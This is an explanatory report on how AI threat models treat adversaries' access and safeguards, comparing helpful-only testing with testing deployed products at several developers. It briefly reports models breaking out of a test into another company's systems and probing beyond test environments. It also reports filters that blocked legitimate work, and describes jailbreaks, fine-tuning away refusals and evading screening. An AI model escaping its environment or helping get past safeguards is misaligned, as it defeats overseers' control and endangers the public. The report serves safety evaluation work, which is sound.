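# Model access and safeguards in threat models for dangerous AI capabilities

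## Adversaries, model access and safeguards

In work on AI misuse, a threat model is a stated account of who could cause which harm with an AI model, and by what steps. For example, a person with no scientific training, working alone, might ask a commercial chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, follow the instructions in a rented laboratory and release the virus. Here the adversary is the untrained person and the harm is an outbreak. Homeowners reason the same way when they decide that a burglar will most likely come in through the kitchen window, and so buy a lock for it and leave the front gate alone.

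A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that severe harm would require. The companies that build the most capable models (mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) use these tests to decide what protections a model needs. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, describes the usual order of work. Staff and outside experts first describe how a harm might come about, then build tests for the steps that matter. The simplest test compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already judged safe. Developers can also pick one step that experts think stops most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory work, and check whether the model gets a person past it. In the most demanding tests, volunteers carry out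 a long stretch of the attack with harmless stand-ins, some with the model's help and some without.

The result of any of these depends on who is assumed to be using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the point at which a given harm becomes feasible to a gate at the top of a ladder made of expertise, money, equipment and materials. Each adversary starts with part of the ladder already built, and the model adds some rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a novice who has no centrifuges, but it may save time for a state that already has a civil nuclear industry.

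What a person can get from an AI model depends as much on how they reach it as on their skill. Two equally skilled people can put the same request to the same model and get opposite results, because one uses the public app, where the model refuses, while the other runs a private copy without the refusal training. An access condition is how the adversary in a threat model reaches the AI model, together with the safeguards that still work at that point.

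### Safeguards and how people lose or remove them

Safeguards are measures against misuse. One is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline some requests, such as requests for instructions on making nerve gas. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model themselves and change how it responds, including what it refuses.

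Filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. They run on the provider's computers, so someone with a private copy of the model can use it without them. Monitoring is slower. The provider's staff and software review activity for suspicious patterns, then close the accounts involved. Some providers also check users' identities before giving them access.

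*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often versions of one OpenAI model family completed requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With the surrounding filters off, an option for approved security workers, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less and to do specialised security work better, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters alone changed almost nothing because the model still refused nearly all the requests. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often the models complied, not whether their help would have worked.

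A helpful-only model almost never declines requests for safety reasons, because its developer has either trained it to follow requests or removed its refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may have to build such a model specially, since they often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. The researchers also found that companies used labels for these models loosely. Meta reported tests of models "without guardrails" that still refused requests, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused.

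Fine-tuning access is the ability to train a model further on one's own data. A law firm might upload a thousand old letters so that the model drafts in the house style. Someone could also use the same service to train the model on a thousand examples of a model answering dangerous questions. Providers screen the uploads, but Bowen and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers got past the screening. They also note that, at the time, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the data.

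### Measuring what a model adds

Elicitation is the effort that testers or adversaries put into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model tested with little elicitation will score lower than the same model tested with more. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort that the adversary could manage and to leave some margin, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

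The baseline is what the adversary could do without the model under test, and uplift is how much more the adversary could do with it. Suppose a home cook with a good cookbook makes a decent soufflé two times in ten, and five times in ten with a chef on the phone. The chef's uplift is three more decent soufflés in every ten attempts. If the cook already had a different chef on the phone, the new chef's uplift might be zero.

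Existing uplift studies measure only part of the route to harm. CSIS reports one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out such a plan also takes laboratory work. A trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on how many completed the multi-stage task. This result is more relevant to a threat model that ends in a release, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

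A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the top level for cybersecurity, Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Thresholds can change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of another AI company.

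A single threshold can also require safeguards for more than one kind of model access. Anthropic policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) required one set of measures against misuse of a model that crossed a given threshold, and another against theft of its weights by "non-state adversaries".

Developers can argue in two ways that a release is safe. The inability argument is that the model cannot give dangerous help even without safeguards. The safeguards argument is that the model could give such help, but its safeguards keep adversaries from getting it. Bowen and colleagues explain that the two arguments support different kinds of release. If a test without safeguards finds no dangerous ability, even publishing the weights is probably safe. If the test finds dangerous ability but the finished product refuses reliably, the company may be able to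 sell access to a model on its own servers. It should not release the weights, because the safeguards argument holds only where the safeguards still run, and it needs very reliable safeguards before it sells fine-tuning.

### Six access conditions

Most lists of adversaries include the ordinary customer, the customer who fine-tunes, the insider, the thief, and the person who downloads a published model. Vetted access, which gives fewer safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, has grown quickly in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity. In April, when Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to only 11 organisations, OpenAI began extending its own programme to thousands of verified defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic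 Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers and weaker blocking filters for qualifying security professionals, which it announced on its *Project Glasswing* page (2026). OpenAI was more restrictive with its strongest specialised model. Only a select group of approved customers got it at first, and by default their API requests must come from approved networks, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

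The table puts the six conditions in order of growing freedom for the adversary.

| Access condition | What the adversary can do | What still restrains them | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model (the product as customers get it) | Ask, rephrase, and try jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans | Anyone who can open an account |
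| Vetted access | Get help in an approved field that the public product declines | Identity checks, monitoring, approved-use limits, legal attestations, some remaining refusals | About 200 organisations for Mythos in June 2026, by Bloomberg's count; thousands of people in OpenAI's programme, according to The Next Web |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | Train the model on chosen examples, including ones that wear away its refusals | Screening of the training data, any filters on the finished model, monitoring, account bans | Any customer to whom the provider sells the service |
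| Insider with an unmitigated model | Put any request to a helpful-only model, with no need for a jailbreak | Permissions, logs, colleagues, the law; the weights stay on company machines | Few: employees, contractors and partners with the right clearance |
| Stolen weights (parameters taken from a developer that meant to keep them private) | Run and retrain a private copy out of the provider's sight | Refusals until someone trains them away; the cost of hardware and skill | One group at first; anyone at all if the thieves pass the file on |
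| Open weights (parameters published for anyone to download, run and change) | The same, lawfully, and with modified versions that other people share | The same, and nobody can recall the file | Anyone who can download it |

This order is approximate, since a vetted user of GPT-5.6-Cyber probably gets more help with hacking than someone who fine-tunes a general model clumsily. The number of people with access also does not rise steadily with the freedom they have. It is large for the deployed model, small for insider access and enormous for open weights. Insiders may therefore pose a high risk per person and still add little to total risk, or add a great deal, depending on how much harm a single insider could do. Bloomberg's figure of 200 refers to organisations, and a large bank or power company may have many people using the model.

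The restraints on insiders are the hardest to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. But it presents this monitoring as a way to catch unsafe behaviour by the model, which leaves open whether the same system would detect an employee using an obedient model for a bad purpose.

### The adversary's access and the tester's access

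The access that a threat model assumes an adversary has is separate from the access that a developer actually gives testers, but the two are easy to confuse because the same terms (helpful-only, fine-tuning, API) describe both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into levels, from sending prompts to inspecting and retraining the model's internals.

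A test can misjudge risk when the testers' access to a model differs from the adversary's, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show. The standard product completes 1.5% of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0%. An outside team that tests only the standard product might conclude that the model offers attackers very little. That conclusion would greatly understate the risk from a corrupt employee of an approved security firm who has access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the team instead tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and the adversary were a teenager with an ordinary account, the result would overstate the help the teenager would get, unless the teenager found a way around the safeguards.

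It can make sense to deliberately give testers more access than the adversaries in the threat model have. Charnock and colleagues want testers to have helpful-only models and the option of switching filters off, because the safeguards on a public product can hide the upper limit of what the model can do. They think fine-tuning access is especially valuable where users can modify the model themselves. Giving testers helpful-only models also adds a risk, since a malicious tester with one is an insider of the kind in the table. In practice, testers have often had less access than the adversaries. Bowen and colleagues' 2025 survey of the field found that independent testers mostly saw models with the safeguards on.

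### What people disagree about

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what a test should assume. Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

- Does removing refusals reveal what a model can do? A helpful-only model answers, but testers may still fail to draw out its best work, and the process that removed the refusals may have changed its abilities.
- How long do safeguards last? The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later, as people find better prompts and tools. Anyone who expects that to happen quickly will want to test as though the safeguards had already gone.
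- Which baseline is right? A model may give a large uplift over an internet search and hardly any over an open-weight model that the adversary could download instead.
- What does a result prove? If a product refuses every dangerous request in a test, Bowen and colleagues argue, the test has set only a lower bound on the harm, because nobody can try every jailbreak. A helpful-only model that fails a test is better evidence, but only as good as the elicitation behind it.

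## Testing as if the safeguards were already bypassed

Some testers assume that the adversary has already got past the safeguards. They test a helpful-only model with the filters off to measure how much dangerous help it can give, and they test separately how hard that help is to reach. Anthropic wrote this assumption into its safety policy and was still testing models this way in 2026, after it had dropped the wording.

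### The argument for it

Safeguards can fail after release because a company's testers can try only the jailbreaks they know or manage to invent in the time they have, while anyone with an account can look for others after launch. A universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, does the most damage because once one person finds it, everyone else can copy it. This was part of Anthropic's reasoning in May 2025, when it narrowed the list of insiders that its security measures had to stop. In a note reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explained that the scenarios behind its lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve large numbers of people with access to unguarded models, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of a model.

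Weights can leak all the same, and a thief's copy is beyond the reach of monitoring and account bans.

If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can partly correct the mistake, for example by quickly changing its filters after learning of a jailbreak. Once the weights are published, the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Developers should therefore find out what a model can do without safeguards before they release its weights.

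The last step is the inability argument, which rests on a rough piece of arithmetic:

extra harm = (number of adversaries who get past the safeguards) × (extra harm each can do with the model's help)

Testing the finished product gives evidence about how likely its safeguards are to be bypassed, while testing the model without safeguards gives evidence about how much harm could follow if they are. The likelihood of a bypass is hard to estimate because it depends on what many people think of trying over the following year. But if the potential harm is close to zero, that likelihood hardly matters, and the developer doesn't have to prove that its filters will hold.

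The weak point of an inability argument is its claim that a model "cannot" do something, which in practice means that the testers could not get the model to do it. A careful argument therefore needs a margin. Anthropic has tried to quantify how large that margin should be and given up.

### What Anthropic committed to in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. A full assessment was due whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of improvements in prompting, tools and further training. The second trigger could apply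 to a model whose weights had not changed.

Staff had to map the most likely and most damaging threat models, run tests, try to elicit the model's best performance, and forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round. For elicitation, Anthropic wrote that researchers should "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

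In the same passage, Anthropic still assumed that attackers had limited skill and money. Researchers had to show that they could not get results useful enough to be dangerous, given enough resources to stand in for "realistic attackers", who might have fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model take many steps and use tools). A footnote limits the techniques to those available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. It also adds a margin in case someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steals it in the months after the test and improves it. Anthropic conceded there that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

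The original 2023 policy was more exact. It required Anthropic to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 in favour of matching the efforts it expected from adversaries, because it considered specific methods likely to go out of date. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations from the first year lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Removing refusals would not have fixed the problem, because a model with no safeguards will still look weaker than it is if testers ask each question only once.

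### What the 2026 versions kept

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dropped the elicitation clause, along with the instructions to remove harmlessness training and minimise refusals. It has no chapter on capability assessment. Version 3.4, in force from July, has only a general promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, with capability evaluations as an example.

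Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still covers jailbreaks and theft, but as part of the conclusion that a developer has to defend. Anthropic says that once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. A product's refusals are weak evidence about what someone could do with stolen weights, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without safeguards or show that theft is very unlikely. Version 2.2 included instructions for how Anthropic's researchers should test, but version 3.4 leaves them to work that out.

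The sentence also appears among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. It is vague about tests because, it says, it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is probably true, and its tests do change quickly. But outsiders could once check a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) against a written rule about refusals, and now they can only check it against the company's previous practice.

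Anthropic has also loosened its commitments on how it responds to a bad result. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Its firm commitments to delay now depend on where competitors stand, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

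### Running the test

Testers first need a helpful-only variant of the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some had been through broad safety training, some were helpful-only, and one was the final release candidate. A large gap between the safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots on the same task suggests that safety training is lowering the score without removing the ability.

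Evaluators then have to check that the variant complies. If a model declines half the questions and the scoring software marks each refusal as a wrong answer, the model looks about half as capable as it is. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's check of its own dangerous capability evaluations. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the helpful-only snapshot, the final one and two partly trained ones. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of these. Deliberate inaccuracy is harder to catch than refusal, because a wrong step in a laboratory protocol may not be obvious. Anthropic called the check lightweight, and a grader from the same model family could share some of the tested model's blind spots. Even a variant that passes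 may not show everything the model can do.

Testing as if the safeguards were already bypassed also means using the most effective prompts, many attempts and good tools. Weak tools can unintentionally distort a result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams, some of them experts, used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological and chemical problems. The teams reported significant operational trouble, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. An adversary with better software would not have had that trouble, so the exercise may understate what the model can do.

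The last step is to compare the results with the threshold, and the Mythos 5.2 exercise shows how much this depends on judgement. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was still short of its threshold for novel weapons. The blogger agrees but fairly asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic defines the threshold in words, as the ability to stand in for scarce human experts, and nobody has published a rule for deciding whether 3 out of 10, or 15 days, meets it.

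This kind of testing also creates risks. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that models running with their safeguards disabled may probe beyond the test environment. After incidents of its own, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. These precautions are sensible, but real adversaries have internet access, and a model tested without it may score lower than it would for them. Keeping a helpful-only copy also gives insiders and thieves another model to steal.

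### What Anthropic tested and concluded in 2026

"Without safeguards" can mean several things in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, includes two of them. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign in simulation. This variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. For tests of how the model behaved when it wrote code or operated a computer, Anthropic removed only the extra safeguards it applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which implies that its refusal training was still in effect.

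A third arrangement is to release one underlying model in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a public version, Fable, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and a version for approved users, Mythos, with more permissive ones. Anthropic assessed the overall risk on Mythos. This is closer to testing an unguarded model than a test of Fable would be, but Mythos still has some safeguards.

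These differences can be large. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly all advanced hacking requests after OpenAI removed its filters. A reader who sees "safeguards disabled" beside a score needs to know whether the model's refusals were also removed. This matters less for some tests than for others. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, in which Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled" rediscovered 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Because both models found more than four in five, refusals cannot have lowered either score by much.

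Anthropic puts Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 above CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It puts all three below CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

So Anthropic relies on both kinds of argument for a single model. For novel weapons it uses the inability argument, because Opus 5.5 kept several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1, and those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace an expert. For known weapons Anthropic can no longer use that argument and depends on its safeguards.

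The inability argument for novel weapons is also getting weaker. In June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced adversaries, and that its verdict on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The verdict on Opus 5.5 rested partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. If each new model differs only modestly from the last, a developer relying on such comparisons could cross a threshold without any single step looking alarming. thezvi has a similar worry and doubts that the method would warn of a sudden jump.

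### Why crossing a threshold does not bar release

Testing a model without safeguards shows a developer which protections it needs, much as a zoo can work out which enclosures need a moat by considering what each animal could do to a visitor with nothing in the way. A dangerous result doesn't necessarily rule out using the model, just as zoos keep lions despite the harm they could do without barriers.

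Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. In the second case, Anthropic had to show, among other things, that adversaries with realistic access were highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously harmful help from any generally available system, and that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It had to protect the weights against most thieves. It also had to test the model again, against the next threshold, because safeguards designed for one level of danger might not be enough for a higher one.

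If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps, such as blocking some answers or having a weaker model answer all questions on a subject. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's strong safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. Help Net Security explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers it, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

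Crossing a capability threshold can rule out some kinds of release in practice. Anthropic noted in 2025 that a model might never pass the required tests against misuse if the company published its weights or sold unmoderated fine-tuning to untrusted users.

### Objections

Critics can say that testing a model without its safeguards overstates the risk of a product that refuses harmful requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. If so, a score from a model without those safeguards describes a system that no customer can buy. Ryan summarised Anthropic's advice on evaluations as measuring whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do.

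The objection is right that the helpful-only score does not measure the risk from the product, but this is not a flaw in the test. The test shows how much depends on the safeguards, which a developer needs to know before deciding how much to spend on them. The objection does apply to a company or newspaper that publishes the score alone. Measuring the risk from the product also requires testing the product.

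Another criticism is that the method treats every adversary as the strongest one. This mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's 2025 rules, which assumed the safeguards were bypassed but kept the adversary's other limits. The lower weapons threshold concerned people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one concerned state programmes with expert teams. OpenAI instead starts from the access it expects adversaries to have.

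Testing as if safeguards were already bypassed can still overstate the risk. An undergraduate will not steal the weights of a leading model, and a group able to steal them may not want to share them, so thousands of novices would get unguarded access mainly through a universal jailbreak, which the provider can fix. How much a fix helps depends on how long the adversary needs the model. Someone who needs one recipe gets it on the first afternoon, but someone trying to grow a virus may have questions for months as experiments fail, and fixing the jailbreak within a week cuts off most of that help. A test that assumes permanent unguarded access is therefore too pessimistic about the virus grower but about right for the person who needs one recipe. If the weights are stolen or published, it is right for both.

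The third objection is that the results push developers into burdensome measures against harms that ordinary safeguards would have stopped. There is good evidence that such measures block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers would go on blocking some harmless or borderline uses out of caution. By November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before.

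If the company's own claim is right, many of the blocks came from imprecise filters, and better filters could remove them without changing what the test assumes. Filters also don't prevent theft, so spending on security is still necessary however well the product refuses requests. In 2025 Anthropic expected its standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security and related areas.

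The objection is strongest when the test result is unclear. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to add protections whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and it acknowledged that this requirement might apply for a substantial period in which no model was demonstrably close to the threshold. During such a period, a biologist whose harmless question triggers the filter gets an answer from a weaker model, even though the dangerous ability the filter guards against may not exist.

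## Testing the product as users get it

Other testers leave the safeguards on and measure how much dangerous help someone with an ordinary account can get from the deployed model.

### The argument for it

AI does harm through the systems people use, and those systems include much more than a model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for the road layouts, speed limits and weather it will meet, while people working on large language model safety typically look at what a model could do in any setting. A car that is safe on a dry motorway may be dangerous on an icy lane, so a single safety rating for all conditions would mean little.

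The risk from a language model also depends on where it is used. Cohere (2025), which sells models to businesses, considers it unlikely that someone inside a company will use them to write malware, because employers usually control what staff do on company systems. It expects "a different risk profile" for the same models in a consumer chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in things like email scanners and lists of blocked websites. A typical phishing email reads like an ordinary work email asking the reader to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer who wanted the model to refuse all phishing would have to make it refuse to write emails. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly about ordinary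 laboratory work, so a model that reliably refused to help would have to refuse biologists too.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful. This seems right, and the essay already concedes part of it by allowing exceptions. One of the essay's premises is also dated. In 2024 its authors could say that a model's information about pathogens was readily available online, but Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give a beginner meaningful help with a known weapon. The phishing argument doesn't depend on that premise.

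The essay is a better argument for testing a whole system than for counting refusals. Asking five hundred openly malicious questions would reveal nothing about phishing, because no competent phisher would ask openly. Narayanan and Kapoor also want red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to build the strongest attacks they can, as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do, and people who test without safeguards want much the same.

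A more practical argument for testing the deployed model is that most adversaries never get access to a model without safeguards. Someone with an ordinary OpenAI account can benefit from GPT-5.6-Cyber's readiness to help with hacking only if they can get into an approved customer's account. Testing the deployed model also exposes faults in the safeguards. A developer who tested just a helpful-only version could release a filter that misses questions in Portuguese and not find out until someone exploited the gap.

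### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI once tied release to a test of the safeguarded model. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) planned to grade each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Staff would give each model a pre-mitigation score by testing it without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and a post-mitigation score by running the same tests with the safeguards on.

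OpenAI's rule was that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". In the weapons category, a medium model could help experts make a known weapon, while a high one could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, do so. OpenAI could therefore deploy a model that scored high before safeguards if, for example, refusals or limiting access to trusted users lowered its score to medium.

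OpenAI used the pre-mitigation score to set security requirements. If a model scored high before mitigation, OpenAI had to strengthen its protection against theft. This was sensible because thieves may not face the safeguards that customers do.

The problem was how OpenAI planned to measure the safeguards' effect. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety policies called the old approach to misuse "deeply confused". The blogger explains that safeguards usually work if a user just asks a question, but that users can get around them with a jailbreak. Suppose a model without safeguards answers 90 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses correctly. With refusal training it answers only ten, nine of them correctly, so its score falls from 90 to 9. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, and a person with a working jailbreak may get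 close to 90 correct answers.

OpenAI told staff to look for the "worst known case" in the post-mitigation tests too, which could have included jailbreaks, but it didn't specify how hard they should try. The grades were also a poor measure, because they described how much a model could help an expert or a beginner. To judge a safeguard, a developer needs to know how many people will get past it and how much effort that takes. The blogger thinks OpenAI's 2025 rewrite fixed the confusion, because OpenAI can now argue directly that its safeguards are robust, but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

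Microsoft's safety policy, one of 12 company policies collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem. Its lowest risk level for weapons covers a model that "does not respond" to questions about attacks with them, so a refusal can count as evidence of low ability.

### Release criteria at xAI and Cohere

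xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish a number. In August 2025 xAI (2025) made its condition for release "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A model that knew every answer could pass by refusing. xAI could also let vetted users, such as safety auditors and large customers under contract, get answers that it denied to everyone else. For cyberattacks xAI set no such number. It argued that its models were still less capable than a human professional, which is an inability argument, and relied on basic refusals. xAI (2025) kept all of this in its December version.

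How strict a one-in-twenty answer rate is depends on what counts as an attempt. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that xAI had not specified whether testers could use jailbreaks. Even without jailbreaks, an attacker can ask again. If every attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may always refuse one question and always answer another, and xAI might ban the account before the attacker succeeds. Still, the calculation shows why an answer rate should come with a stated number of attempts. AI Lab Watch also found that xAI had not reported whether it met the criterion.

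By the following summer, xAI had dropped the number. Under the version in force since 30 June, xAI (2026) will release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after evaluations and with a safety margin. xAI now says it tests its cyber safeguards against both public and non-public jailbreaks, which answers part of the criticism. But outsiders can't check whether a model's risks are "acceptable". Six months earlier, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had criticised the whole industry for this kind of language and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

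Cohere has no equivalent pass mark. METR lists it as one of three companies, out of 12, whose policies lack capability thresholds, and one of three that set no conditions for halting a release. Its closest equivalent to a criterion is a safety mode that the customer chooses. A publisher that covers violent history can pick "contextual", and an employer with a large workforce can pick "strict", which prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence. Cohere evaluates whether its models keep to the chosen mode. This fits its view that risk depends on context, but it provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could get.

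### Running the test

Testers first describe the attacker's knowledge, equipment and type of account. They also record exactly which version of the product they are testing, because a provider may put different filters on its app and the programming interface (API) it sells to developers. Then they set limits on time and number of attempts, and decide whether the attacker may use published jailbreaks.

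The score has to combine how often the product answers with how good the answers are. Suppose one product answers 40% of dangerous requests and gets a tenth of those right, and another answers 5% and gets them all right. A tester who looked only at how often each product answers would call the second eight times safer, even though it gives correct help on 5% of requests and the first on 4%.

In *FUSE* (September 2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families in this way. They assume an attacker who has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field, can hold long conversations with the model through its API, and has no laboratory. They measured each model's knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions, then ran two tests of what information the product would disclose.

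In the first test, software played the attacker in 298 chemical and biological scenarios, each with a plausible professional excuse for asking. Every conversation lasted five rounds, even if the model refused, and the software chose its next message according to whether the model had refused, partly complied or fully complied. In the second test, the researchers asked 200 open-ended technical questions once each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded how well the product resisted in the conversations and how useful its answers to the questions would be to an attacker. The combined score is the share of questions answered multiplied by the usefulness of the answers. Four of the 12 models show how the results can differ.

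| Model | Resistance over five rounds (0–100) | Open questions answered | Usefulness of the answers to an attacker (0–100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.6 | 82% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.3 | 88% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.3 | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.3 | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 resisted almost perfectly in the conversations but answered 82% of the open questions, mainly because those were technical questions with legitimate uses. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the pass mark. People who couldn't see xAI's questions could learn little from its pass mark of one in twenty.

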